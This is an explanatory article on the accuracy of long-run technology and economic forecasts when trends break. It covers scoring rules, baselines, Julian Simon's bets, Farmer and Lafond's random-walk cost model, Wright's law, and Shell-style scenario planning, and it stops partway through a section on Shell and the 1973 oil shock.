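# The accuracy of long-run technology and economic forecasts when trends break

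## Trends, regime shifts and how a forecast is scored

Long-run forecasting means estimating what a quantity will be ten or more years from now. In 1980, a mining company had reason to estimate the price of copper in 1990, an electric utility to estimate the cost of a solar panel in 2010, and a finance ministry to estimate its country's economic growth over either period. Each could have asked specialists, who might know of a mine about to open or a cheaper way to purify silicon. Each could also have plotted the figures for past decades and extended the trend. This second method, trend extrapolation, assumes that a quantity's past rate of change will continue. It can work well, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), but forecasters have to consider what forces produced the trend, because past figures become a poorer guide when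 those forces change.

Professional forecasters disagree about how much a change in the process behind a trend matters. Some hold that long trends usually continue, and that a forecaster should extrapolate them and bet money on the result, as the economist Julian Simon did in 1980 when he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich on the prices of five metals. Others would have experts write scenarios, which are detailed accounts of possible futures, often without probabilities. Sceptics of both approaches think they fail when the underlying process changes.

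### Two ways for a trend to break

A trend is a persistent direction and rate of change in a series of measurements. For costs and economic output, the rate is usually a percentage per year. For example, a hypothetical cost that starts at 100 and falls 10% a year would reach about 59 after five years and 35 after ten. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal percentage changes cover equal distances, these points lie on a straight line. A straight-line forecast extends that line.

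A regime shift, which statisticians call a structural break, is a lasting change in the process behind a series, so that its past level or rate is no longer a guide to its future. In a level jump, the series changes sharply once and then resumes its old rate. The invented cost would do this if it halved in year five and then went back to falling 10% a year. In a slope change, the rate of change rises or falls, as it would if the cost instead fell 25% a year from year five onwards.

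| Year | Trend continues (the forecast) | Level jump: cost halves once | Slope change: 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 30 | 59 |
| 10 | 35 | 17 | 14 |
| 15 | 21 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 12 | 6 | 0.8 |

After the level jump, the straight-line forecast is twice the true cost in both year ten and year twenty, because the forecast and true costs fall at the same rate. After the slope change, the forecast cost falls 10% a year while the true cost falls 25%, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, each year. The forecast is 20% too high in year six, two and a half times the true cost in year ten, and fifteen times the true cost in year twenty. The level jump causes the larger error up to year eight, so someone who checked the forecast early would misjudge which break was more serious.

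The apparent size of the error also depends on the unit. In money, the gap after the slope change narrows from 21 in year ten to 11 in year twenty, because both the forecast and actual prices are falling. The error might not matter to a household buying one panel, but a government estimating how many panels a fixed budget will buy would be wrong by a factor of fifteen.

Economic series can break in level or in slope. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, treated the crash of 1929 as a change of level and the slowdown in American output after 1973 as a change of slope. Once he allowed for one such break, most of the series he tested fluctuated around a trend and returned to it. Standard tests that ignore the break cannot distinguish such a series from one in which every shock is permanent. But Perron chose the break dates with hindsight, which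 forecasters in 1928 or 1972 did not have.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast has to be precise before anyone can score it, and many old ones are not. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, in which the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy tried to learn from past long-range forecasts, gives examples of both. Anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is too vague to score because it doesn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. Even the cost of a solar panel needs a precise definition. The long price series in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* covers the panel alone, without installation, and joins three compilations, the latest based on European sale prices.

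Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the forecast itself. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, about three percentage points higher. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy still marked the forecast as wrong, because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and the employment rate had already reached 55% in 1985.

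The crudest score is direction, meaning whether the quantity rose or fell as forecast. Anyone who expected the invented cost to fall was right in all three versions, although the cost in year ten ranged from 14 to 35. The size of the error is more informative. An analyst can average the sizes of the errors, or take the square root of the average squared error. The second measure, called the root mean square error, gives large misses extra weight. Percentage errors are larger for forecasts that are too high than for forecasts that are too low by the same ratio. A forecast of 35 for a true value of 14 is 150% too high, while a forecast of 14 for a true value of 35 is only 60% too low. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that most error measures can break down on certain kinds of series, including those whose behaviour shifts over time.

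Many forecasters give both a single number and a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Out of a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety should contain the outcome. If only sixty do, the forecaster was overconfident. An interval must also be narrow enough to be useful. A range from 1 to 1,000 would have contained the invented cost in almost any year, but it would not have helped a buyer. Forecasters can easily set the limits from past data. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, suggests that a forecaster with 100 past observations who wants an upper limit that holds 95% of the time can use the fifth-largest observation. This is sensible while the process stays the same. After a regime shift, the old observations may be far from the new ones, and then both the limits and the central forecast will be wrong.

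The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, introduced by the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. A forecaster who trusts the 10% trend might give only a 10% chance that the invented cost will be below 30 in year ten. If the trend continues, the score is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. If the trend breaks in either of the ways above, the event happens and the score is 0.9 squared, or 0.81. A more doubtful colleague who said 40% would score 0.16 if the trend continues and 0.36 if it breaks. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squares for the event and for its opposite, so the original scale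 runs to 2.

Brier wanted a score that nobody could improve by misstating their real opinion. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by forecasting 100%.

The National Research Council committee thought accuracy desirable but not essential, and preferred to judge a forecast by whether it led to better decisions than people would have made without it. That standard is reasonable, particularly for scenarios, but hard to apply because no one can observe the decisions people would otherwise have made.

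### Baselines and hindcasts

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Open Philanthropy points out that a person can look perfectly calibrated by giving even odds on a series of coin tosses. The remedy is to compare the forecaster with a baseline, a simple rule they must beat to show skill. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and giving a 30% chance every time would have scored a worse 0.42. The forecaster could evidently tell wet days from dry ones, which the score of 0.19 alone would not have shown.

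Two baselines suit long-run forecasts. One is "no change", which uses the latest value as the forecast for every future year, and the other is "the trend continues". For example, the American price of copper was 58 cents a pound in 1970 and 101 cents in 1980, before adjusting for inflation, according to the United States Geological Survey (USGS). No change gives a forecast of 101 cents for both 1990 and 2010. Continuing the 1970s trend of 5.7% a year gives 176 cents for 1990 and 533 cents for 2010. The actual price in 1990 was about 121 cents, based on the world price in FRED's *Global price of Copper*. For 2010, a later USGS table gives an American price of 348 cents.

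Over ten years, the no-change rule was much more accurate, missing by 20 cents while the trend rule missed by 55. Over thirty years the trend rule did better, missing by 185 cents against 247. How hard "the baseline" was to beat for a forecaster in 1980 therefore depended on the rule and the year being forecast. The trend forecast also depends on the line's starting year. Drawn from 1975, when copper cost 64 cents, the line gives about 252 cents for 1990, more than double the actual price. A fair test requires fixing the starting year in advance and stating whether prices are nominal, as all of these are, or real, meaning adjusted for general inflation, because inflation accounts for part of any trend in nominal prices.

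A common way to compare a forecaster with the no-change rule is to divide the forecaster's error by the rule's error, as *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* does for its relative measures. A ratio below 1 means the forecaster beat the rule. For copper, the trend line's ratio is nearly 3 in 1990 and about 0.75 in 2010.

To avoid waiting decades for results, researchers often run a hindcast, in which they make forecasts from a past date using only the data available then and compare them with what followed. They can forecast from a single date or move the date forward step by step and forecast again each time. Moving the date is safer because a single starting year may happen to suit one method, as 1980 does for copper if the test stops at 1990. In both designs, researchers already know what happened after the starting date, which may influence which methods they think are worth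 testing.

### Anticipating a shift and adapting to one

Anticipating a regime shift means forecasting it before it happens, while adapting means noticing that it has begun and quickly changing the forecast. These are separate skills, and there is little evidence that forecasters can anticipate shifts. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, set out what anticipation requires. The break must have causes that precede it, and information about those causes must exist and reach the forecaster in time. The forecaster then needs a model that uses the information, a way to choose that model over the alternatives, and a result accurate enough to act on.

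The three economists illustrated this with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Nobody had the information to predict the earthquake. Once the wave was moving, instruments like those already installed in the Pacific could have provided a warning to the coasts in its path, but the Indian Ocean had none. In economics, the relevant information often lies outside the usual data, in law, politics or technology. For instance, a 1984 British law let banks pay interest on deposits that customers could withdraw at any time, which shifted the demand for money away from what prices and incomes had previously implied. The economists admitted that they had no clear-cut economic example of a break that had been forecast. They also noted that if people believe a warning, they may prevent the event, which makes the forecast look wrong.

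Adapting to a break has a better record. British inflation passed 9% in late 2022, after the end of the pandemic lockdowns, disrupted supply chains and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Bank of England's forecasts missed the rise badly. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, attribute the failure partly to shocks that no one could have predicted and partly to slow reactions. They argue that the slow reactions were avoidable because a run of forecast errors can show what has changed. If the old line is too high once and then correct again, the odd value was an outlier. A constant error suggests a jump in level, and an error that grows in one direction suggests a new slope. In the invented series, the old line is 100% too high every year after the level jump, but 20%, then 44%, then 73% too high after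 the slope change.

The same three economists tested this in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (2026). They simulated a series with 80 past observations and random noise of about 2.5% a year, then changed its growth rate. Their method detected a change of ten percentage points more than 90% of the time after one new observation, and a change of five points after two. In a hindcast on monthly British prices, they found several breaks between 2021 and 2024, each detectable after a couple of large errors. One set of revised forecasts stayed close to actual inflation for 16 months, through the peak and the decline that followed. The correction works only until the next break, and it can do harm if the forecaster mistakes a temporary outlier for a new trend, so they usually waited for a second large error.

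Adjusting forecasts after a shift can make them less accurate, even when the shift is real. In the 2011 simulations by Castle and colleagues, the average level of a series moved by four times the usual size of its random noise. Every realistic method failed to predict the shift. Afterwards, an unadjusted model's forecasts were still off by about 4.1 units, while those of a model that added its latest error to the next forecast were off by about 1.5. That correction also carries the latest noise into the next forecast, so it made forecasts worse when the shift was smaller than the noise.

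The effect of a break on a forecast also depends on how much past data the method uses. *SynForecast* (2026) describes a test on pairs of artificial monthly series that were identical except for a level jump in one. A rule that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier lost accuracy only if the jump fell within the last year. A neural network that used only the latest 18 months handled older jumps but forecast badly after recent ones. A smoothing method fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy from any jump at least six months old.

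All of this helps a forecaster who can revise. A forecaster who noticed by year seven that the hypothetical cost was falling 25% a year could have drawn a new line from that year's cost of 33 and correctly forecast 14 for year ten. But the year-zero forecast would still be 35, and a bet on it would still lose.

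## The case for extrapolating trends and betting on them

Julian Simon thought that people who predicted the end of a long favourable trend were usually wrong. He argued on economic grounds that raw materials would keep getting cheaper, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to bet against him. Researchers who study the cost of technologies have since made a statistical case for extrapolation that does not depend on Simon's economics. They estimate how far a trend forecast is likely to miss.

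### Simon's argument

Simon measured scarcity by price. In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, a chapter he drafted in 1993 for a new edition of his book on resources, he argued that the amount of work or other goods needed to buy copper matters much more than the amount left in the ground, which nobody can measure. If copper were running out, traders who saw the shortage coming would store the metal to sell later, which would raise the price before the shortage arrived.

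In Simon's theory, more people with higher incomes buy more copper, and its price goes up. This gives miners a reason to look for new deposits, engineers to find substitutes, and users to get by with less. Many of these attempts fail, at the expense of the people who make them. Some succeed, and Simon claimed in the conclusion to *The Ultimate Resource* that prices then end up lower than before the shortage.

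Ordinary supply and demand can explain why a price comes back down after a shortage, but not why it would fall below its old level. Simon's explanation was that the search for solutions produces knowledge, which outlasts the shortage and spreads to people who did not pay for it. Suppose a shortage raises the price of a metal from 100 to 150, and a company can now afford to develop a new smelting process. If the new process produces the metal for 80, nobody will return to the old method when the shortage ends. Simon thought this depended on economic freedom and secure property rights, since people who cannot keep their gains have little reason to search.

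The mechanism does not guarantee that the new cost will be 80 rather than 120, so Simon relied on the historical record. By his reading, most raw materials had become cheaper since at least 1800, both in hours of work and relative to other goods, and he treated this long decline as the best guide to the future. He advised forecasters to use data going back as far as possible and to ask first whether there is a convincing reason to think the future will differ from the past. If there is none, they should look for a reasonable explanation of the trend. He thought they should extend the trend if they had a solid explanation, or if the data were overwhelming even without one.

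The rival method, which Simon associated with engineers, starts from the known stock of a resource and subtracts the expected use each year. He compared this to judging a racehorse by a vet's inspection when its past results are available. He argued in *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?* that known stocks are a poor starting point because companies look for more ore when their known reserves run low. American copper reserves equalled 40 years of production in 1934 and 57 years in 1974, despite the mining in between.

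The argument fails if the past and the future do not belong to what Simon called the same statistical universe. By his account, metal prices had fallen because better technology lowered costs by more than the move from richer to poorer ores raised them. The fall would end if depletion began to raise costs faster than technology lowered them. It could also end if a change in law or politics removed the reward for finding new supplies. Simon thought technological progress was speeding up, so a trend line would, if anything, forecast too small a fall. But past prices could not confirm this judgement about his own time, and he admitted that prediction is always a leap of faith.

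Simon's bets required less than his theory did, because he offered to bet only on the direction of prices and would have won even if their fall had slowed. He accepted that war, weather and politics cause shortages in the short run, and he did not say how many years the response would take, so he could lose a ten-year bet and still be right over a century. Ehrlich, by contrast, expected population growth to deplete resources quickly and raise their prices steeply, according to Our World in Data (2025). A decade of falling prices was therefore stronger evidence against Ehrlich's view than a decade of rising prices would have been against Simon's.

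### What a bet adds

After winning his 1980 bet with Ehrlich, Simon kept offering new bets. In *Resources and Population* (1996), he offered to bet a week's or a month's pay that any trend in material human welfare would improve, and let his opponent choose the trend, the country and the year. This kept Simon from picking a series that favored him, although he still decided what kind of trend qualified.

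Before two people can bet, they have to agree on what they are forecasting. To bet on a warning that resources will run short, they have to specify a metal, a price series, a date and a rule about inflation. A bet also makes bluffing expensive. Econlib (2013) quotes with approval the economist Alex Tabarrok, who makes this point by calling a bet a tax on bullshit. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, imagined a food company that tried to hide the dangers of its peanut butter by betting heavily that it was safe. Employees who knew the truth could quietly take the other side and profit.

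Bets also build up a public record over time. Hanson cites Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of the weather, who bet against odds that a bookmaker took from Britain's weather service. Corbyn made about 25 bets a month for six months and won 80% of them. With about 150 results, luck is an unlikely explanation if the bets were reasonably independent. Ten-year bets build a record much more slowly. Someone who makes one each at 30, 40 and 50 will have three results at 60.

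Each result also reveals little about how confident the two sides were. If both care only about the money, an even-money bet shows only that each side puts its own chance of winning above one half, which could be 51% for one and 99% for the other.

The odds people accept on a bet help show how confident they are in a forecast. Suppose Anna agrees to pay Ben $400 if the real price of copper is higher in ten years, and Ben agrees to pay her $100 if it is lower. Anna breaks even on average if the chance of a lower price is 400/(400 + 100), or 80%. If she thinks the chance is 90%, she expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $400, or $50. If she thinks it is 70%, she expects to lose $50. Her offer therefore implies that she thinks the chance is above 80%, and Ben's acceptance implies that he thinks the chance of a higher price is above 20%. If Anna then refuses to risk $900 to win $100 on the same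 outcome, she probably thinks the chance of a lower price is between 80% and 90%.

People can also use odds to bet on a theory they think is probably wrong. Hanson gives the example of the meteorologist Alfred Wegener, whose colleagues called his 1915 theory of continental drift impossible. Wegener could have offered to risk one unit to win four, claiming only a 20% chance of being right. His colleagues would then have had to bet against him or leave that estimate unchallenged.

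Winning a single bet is modest evidence for the winner's theory. For example, Anna's theory might give a price fall an 80% chance and Ben's might give it 30%. If the price then falls, an onlooker who had thought the two theories equally likely should give Anna's about a 73% chance of being right. The evidence is weaker if the terms happened to favour one side. Sabin (2013), in *Betting the Future of the Planet*, notes that the 1980 bet began at the end of a decade of mostly rising metal prices, and that Simon might not have won from another starting date.

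A bet's threshold matters as much as its date. In 2005 the investment banker Matthew Simmons bet the journalist John Tierney and Simon's widow, Rita, that the price of oil would rise from about $65 a barrel to an average of more than $200 in 2010. The average was $80, according to Sabin. Simmons was badly wrong, but the price had still risen, so the result did not support a forecast of cheaper oil.

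People can also choose which bets to refuse. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on indicators they had selected, and he turned it down. *Care to Wager Again?*, by Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, found that the outcomes favoured Ehrlich and Schneider over the first ten years. Its first part concludes that the longer-run results were mixed, and that Simon's preferred indicators, which measured human welfare directly, would mostly have favoured him.

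Most people who make forecasts never bet on them. When someone asked in 2013 why people who favour betting do not bet more, the economist Bryan Caplan replied that it was very hard to get people who were wrong to bet. But refusing a bet doesn't prove that someone is bluffing, since they may dislike gambling or have no money to spare.

The stakes in bets are often too small to change anyone's mind. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows describes a $100 bet that the climatologist Hugh Ellsaesser, a sceptic of global warming, lost to James Hansen when 1990 set a heat record. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had been lucky and that his own opinion had not changed. Larger sums do not guarantee better judgement. Simon described how Japanese buyers, alarmed by the oil embargo of 1973, bought copper, iron ore and other materials in huge quantities and were soon trying to get out of their contracts.

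In a ten-year bet, whether the stakes earn interest can matter more than the odds. Warren Buffett bet the investment firm Protégé Partners that an index fund would outperform a set of hedge funds over a decade, and each side bought government bonds that would pay $500,000 at the end. The bonds cost $318,250, Buffett wrote in a shareholder letter that Hedge Fund Alpha reprinted, so a dollar payable in ten years was worth about 64 cents. If two people had instead each given $100 to a friend who kept the cash in a drawer, the winner's $200 would have been worth only $127 at the start, and the even-money bet would have made sense only to someone at least 79% sure of winning. Hanson proposes having a bank hold the stakes and pay interest on them, which brings the break-even chance back to 50%.

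### The trend as a random walk

To offer sensible odds, a forecaster needs a probability, and a trend line alone does not supply one. The statistical version of trend extrapolation does. It begins with the generalised form of Moore's law, under which a technology's cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) exp(μt)

Here p(0) is the cost today, p(t) is the cost t years from now, and exp is the exponential function. The rate μ is negative when the cost is falling. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year, so a cost of 100 drops to about 37 after ten years.

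Real costs do not follow such a smooth curve, so the model needs a term for random shocks. One option is to assume that costs scatter around a fixed line and that each shock disappears by the following year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead. Writing y for the natural logarithm of the cost, their model is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

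Each year the log cost changes by the drift, μ, plus a random shock, n(t), with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Because each year starts from wherever the last one ended, the shocks accumulate. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, the best forecast for every later year is also 20% higher. In the terms used earlier, every shock is a small level jump, but there are no slope changes because the drift is constant. Most of Farmer and Lafond's cost series were too short to test statistically which kind of shock was more realistic, but the random walk produced better forecasts than several alternatives.

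The point forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest cost and continues at the average past rate:

forecast of y(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ

The estimated drift, μ̂, is the average of the last m yearly changes in the log cost. These changes add up to the difference between the first and last log costs, so only those two observations affect the estimate. The 1980 copper forecast of 176 cents for 1990 used the same rule, with the 1970 and 1980 prices as the two observations. Converted back from logarithms, the forecast is a median, so under the model the true cost is equally likely to be above or below it.

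The forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and their variances add up to K²τ after τ years. The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong, and an error in a rate produces a gap that grows in proportion to time, so its contribution to the squared error is K²τ²/m. Farmer and Lafond add a correction because K too has to come from the data. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is

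(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The formula requires m to be greater than 3. Because m counts yearly changes, the forecaster needs m + 1 years of cost data.

With 21 years of cost data, m is 20. For a forecast ten years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/20, or 15. Ten of the 15 come from future shocks and five from uncertainty about the drift. The correction, 19/17, raises the total to 16.8. Its square root is 4.1, so the typical error is about four times a typical yearly shock. With only six years of data, m would be 5 and the typical error would be nearly eight times the yearly shock.

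Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 for solar panels. For a product with those values that costs 100 today, the median forecast for year ten is 37, given the same 21 years of data. The typical error is a factor of about 1.85 in either direction, or from 20 to 68. The 95% prediction interval runs from about 11 to 124, so there is some chance that the cost won't fall at all, even with this fairly steady trend.

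That interval is still too narrow because real shocks are not independent. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, and their simple formula gave squared errors about half as large as those they observed. After they allowed for the correlation between neighbouring years, the formula matched their hindcast errors well. The same correction widens the 95% interval in the example to roughly 7 to 188.

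### Wright's law

Under Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, whatever anyone does. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that they fall as producers gain experience. In Wright's law, the cost depends on cumulative production, Q, the total number of units that producers have ever made:

p = p(0) × (Q/Q(0))^ω

The exponent ω is negative for an improving technology, and each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^ω. For example, if ω is −0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%. A product that costs 100 after the first 1,000 units will cost 80 after 2,000, 64 after 4,000 and 51 after 8,000.

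Moore's and Wright's laws give the same forecast if cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate. If it doubles every three years, the cost falls 20% every three years, or about 7.2% a year, and both laws give a cost of 51 in year nine. In logarithms, Moore's drift equals Wright's exponent multiplied by the growth rate of cumulative production, μ = ωr. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies it examined, which makes the two laws hard to tell apart using past data.

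Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down. Suppose the starting cost is 100. If a government subsidy makes cumulative production double every 18 months, it will double six times in nine years, and Wright's law predicts a cost of 26. If factories close and production stops, Wright's law predicts that the cost will stay at 100. Moore's law predicts 51 in both cases. A forecaster who plots cost against time may therefore see a break in the trend even though the relationship between cost and production has remained stable.

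This advantage depends on knowing future production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) assumed that the forecaster knew it, but real forecasters have to predict it too. They consider Moore's law more convenient when business continues as usual, and Wright's law more useful for judging a policy, provided that experience lowers costs. Falling costs may also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper.

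A production boom also makes a forecast from Wright's law less certain, even if the forecaster sees the boom coming, because a small error in the estimated fall in costs per doubling of cumulative production matters more when there are more doublings. In Lafond and colleagues' error formula, if past growth was steady, doubling the growth rate of production quadruples the part of the squared error that comes from estimating the exponent. With m = 20 and τ = 10, the sum of the two parts rises from 15 to 30.

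### Extrapolating without a theory of causes

Critics can object that a trend line doesn't explain why costs fall, so it can't show when they will stop falling. This objection applies fully to Moore's law but less to Simon, who had a theory, although he was willing to extrapolate without one if the data were strong enough. Farmer and Lafond accept that every technology has its own causes of change, but found that they could forecast costs reasonably well without knowing what those causes were.

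Defenders of trend extrapolation argue that the errors of their method are at least known. Experts may understand the causes and still be biased by self-interest or their colleagues' opinions, and it is hard to establish how accurate they usually are. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. A trend forecaster can estimate the odds from thousands of hindcasts. For the example product that costs 100 today, the simple random walk gives about a 95% chance that the cost will be lower in ten years. Allowing for correlated shocks reduces the chance to about 89%, at which a forecaster who trusted the model could risk up to $8 to win $1.

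The odds are "known" only if future errors resemble past ones. Farmer and Lafond's data include breaks in trend, so their measured errors reflect breaks of the size and frequency that occurred in those series. A larger break, or a run of them, would make the stated odds wrong. The odds also depend on the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They chose which to drop using the full history of each series, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. They recommended using trend forecasts alongside expert judgement, not as a replacement for it.

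## The case for expert scenarios

Trend forecasters can estimate how large their errors are likely to be, but extrapolating a trend cannot predict a change in its direction. Supporters of scenarios argue that people who understand what drives a trend can sometimes describe such a change before it appears in the data. The best-known supporter was Pierre Wack, a French economist who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s.

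Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, accepted that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, because the world often stays much the same. He thought this usual success made them dangerous, because "sooner or later forecasts will fail when they are needed most". In the summer of 1981, for example, five prominent forecasters gave a median forecast of 2.1% growth for the American economy in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

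Wack's example of a foreseeable turn was a flood on the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. A trend line fitted to the water level at Benares would show nothing unusual until the flood arrived. Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. The 2004 tsunami was predictable in the same sense once the wave was moving.

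He also argued that people can prepare for some events without knowing the date. Typhoons are common enough in the Philippines that builders there make roofs strong, and the only uncertainty is when a storm will hit.

### Building scenarios

A scenario team starts with a future date and a question that matters to some decision. In an early trial at Shell's French subsidiary, Wack asked what kind of market the company would face over the next 15 years. The team then lists the driving forces, such as population, incomes, laws and competing fuels, and separates the near-certain from the uncertain. The number of adults in France 15 years later was nearly certain, because most of them had already been born. How much natural gas would compete with oil was uncertain, as was whether French law, which favoured national oil companies, would have to change to suit the European Community.

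Next, the team picks the uncertainties that would make the most difference and combines their possible outcomes. Ten uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 1,024 combinations, so the team can keep only a few uncertainties. Wack kept two, gas supply and the law, which gave four combinations. The team writes a story for each combination it keeps, working out what would have to happen first and how companies and governments would respond. Finally, it identifies signposts, observable events that would show which story is coming true. For a story about oil producers restricting supply, the signposts might be the disappearance of spare capacity, then a cap on one country's output, then a price rise that brings no extra oil. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) quotes a summary by the business journalist Art Kleiner in which the planners use what they have learned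 from the stories to begin the process again.

Wack was disappointed with his four French scenarios because each suggested an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted. He concluded that combining uncertainties was only a first step, and that the useful work was finding out which outcomes were impossible. The number of scenarios also affects how people use them. Shell's planners at first wrote six or seven at a time, and later three, but managers given three tended to treat the middle one as a forecast. From 1989 the planners usually wrote two, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive.

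A Delphi survey also draws on expert knowledge, but it produces numbers. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed the method in the 1950s. A coordinator might ask twenty engineers, separately and anonymously, when a fusion power plant will first sell electricity. The coordinator sends everyone the median answer and the range covering the middle half of the answers, asks those outside that range for their reasons, circulates the reasons, and invites everyone to revise. After a few rounds the answers usually move closer together. The vague 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" came from a Delphi survey.

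Anonymity makes it harder for a senior expert to dominate the others, although the answers may still converge because people don't like to be outliers. The median can also hide a disagreement about causes. Suppose half the engineers expect fusion power in 2035 because they think a new magnet will work, and the other half expect it in 2080 because they think it won't. The median is about 2057, which none of them expects. A scenario team would write one story in which the magnet works and one in which it fails, with the magnet tests as a signpost.

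### The surprise-free projection

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn did much to turn scenarios into a method for civilian planning. In 1967 he published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener, a colleague at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded. They began with thirteen broad trends in Western society that they expected to continue for at least 33 years. From these they built a "surprise-free" projection, the future that would follow if current trends developed as informed people expected. They then changed some of its assumptions to produce "canonical variations".

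In passages quoted at length in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Kahn and Wiener explained that their surprise-free projection might have a probability well below one in a hundred and still be more probable than any of 999 alternatives. They expected at least one turning point, and probably several, over any period of decades. If the chance of a turning point were 5% each year, the chance of getting through 33 years without one would be 0.95³³, or about 18%. The chance that the whole projection is right would be lower still, because other parts of it could also be wrong.

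The surprise-free projection serves as a verbal baseline. It gives readers a common starting point for disagreement about the future, and the variations show which assumptions matter. The book also listed 100 technical innovations that do seem to have been meant as forecasts. A later panel judged fewer than half of them accurate.

### World3 and the mathematics of overshoot

The builders of a simulation model have to state each cause as an equation, and a computer works out the consequences. In 1972 Donella Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, an international group of business leaders, scientists and officials. Their model, World3, covered the world from 1900 to 2100. Its main stocks, meaning quantities that build up or run down over time, were population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable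 resources and persistent pollution.

Feedback loops connect the stocks. Some reinforce growth, since more people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which become new factories. Others hold growth back because machines wear out, hunger and pollution raise the death rate, and mining poorer ores takes more equipment for each tonne of metal.

The last of these loops can turn growth into decline. Suppose 100 units of capital produce 30 units of output a year, people reinvest a third of the output, and 7 units of capital wear out, so capital grows by 3 units. Now suppose poorer ores tie up 40 of the 100 units in mining. The other 60 produce 18 units of output, and people reinvest 6. Since 7 units still wear out, capital shrinks by 1. No one could have foreseen this decline from the earlier growth figures.

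Delays explain why World3 overshoots its limits instead of levelling off. Imagine a population that grows 3% a year and can safely reach 100 million, but whose pollution takes 20 years to do visible harm. Twenty years after passing the limit, when the harm first shows, the population will be about 181 million. If the pollution has also ruined farmland, the population may have to fall below 100 million because the land can no longer support that many. World3 contains several such delays. Pollution takes years to affect health, parents take time to want smaller families, and a young population keeps growing for decades after they do.

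In the book's standard run, which assumes the system keeps working as it had in the past, industrial output and population grow into the 21st century and then fall, mainly because resources become too costly to extract. When the modellers doubled the initial resources, output grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse. The model produces a slope change without any outside shock. But that result depends on assumptions about limits, including a fixed initial stock of resources, and Simon thought forecasts should not start from such assumptions.

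Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022) reports that Wack read *The Limits to Growth* before its publication and chose a looser method. A colleague recalled that Wack regarded computer modelling as "the enemy of thought". Other Shell planners used models to check that their stories were consistent, and later planners built a large world energy model for their 2007 scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers list three developments that did not fit the model: the 2008 financial crisis, the American shale gas boom, and Germany's faster move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Yet the planners had already used the model to trace the effects of a deep recession, which helped them present scenarios to Shell's executives within days of Lehman Brothers' collapse.

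### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

Shell set up a planning department in 1959, and its first exercises simply extended past trends, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. From 1965 the company used a computer system to plan six years ahead. In January 1971 a Shell study still did not allow for an oil price above $2.75 a barrel in 1975 or $3.50 in 1985, according to *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022), a memoir by an economist who joined the scenario team in 1974.

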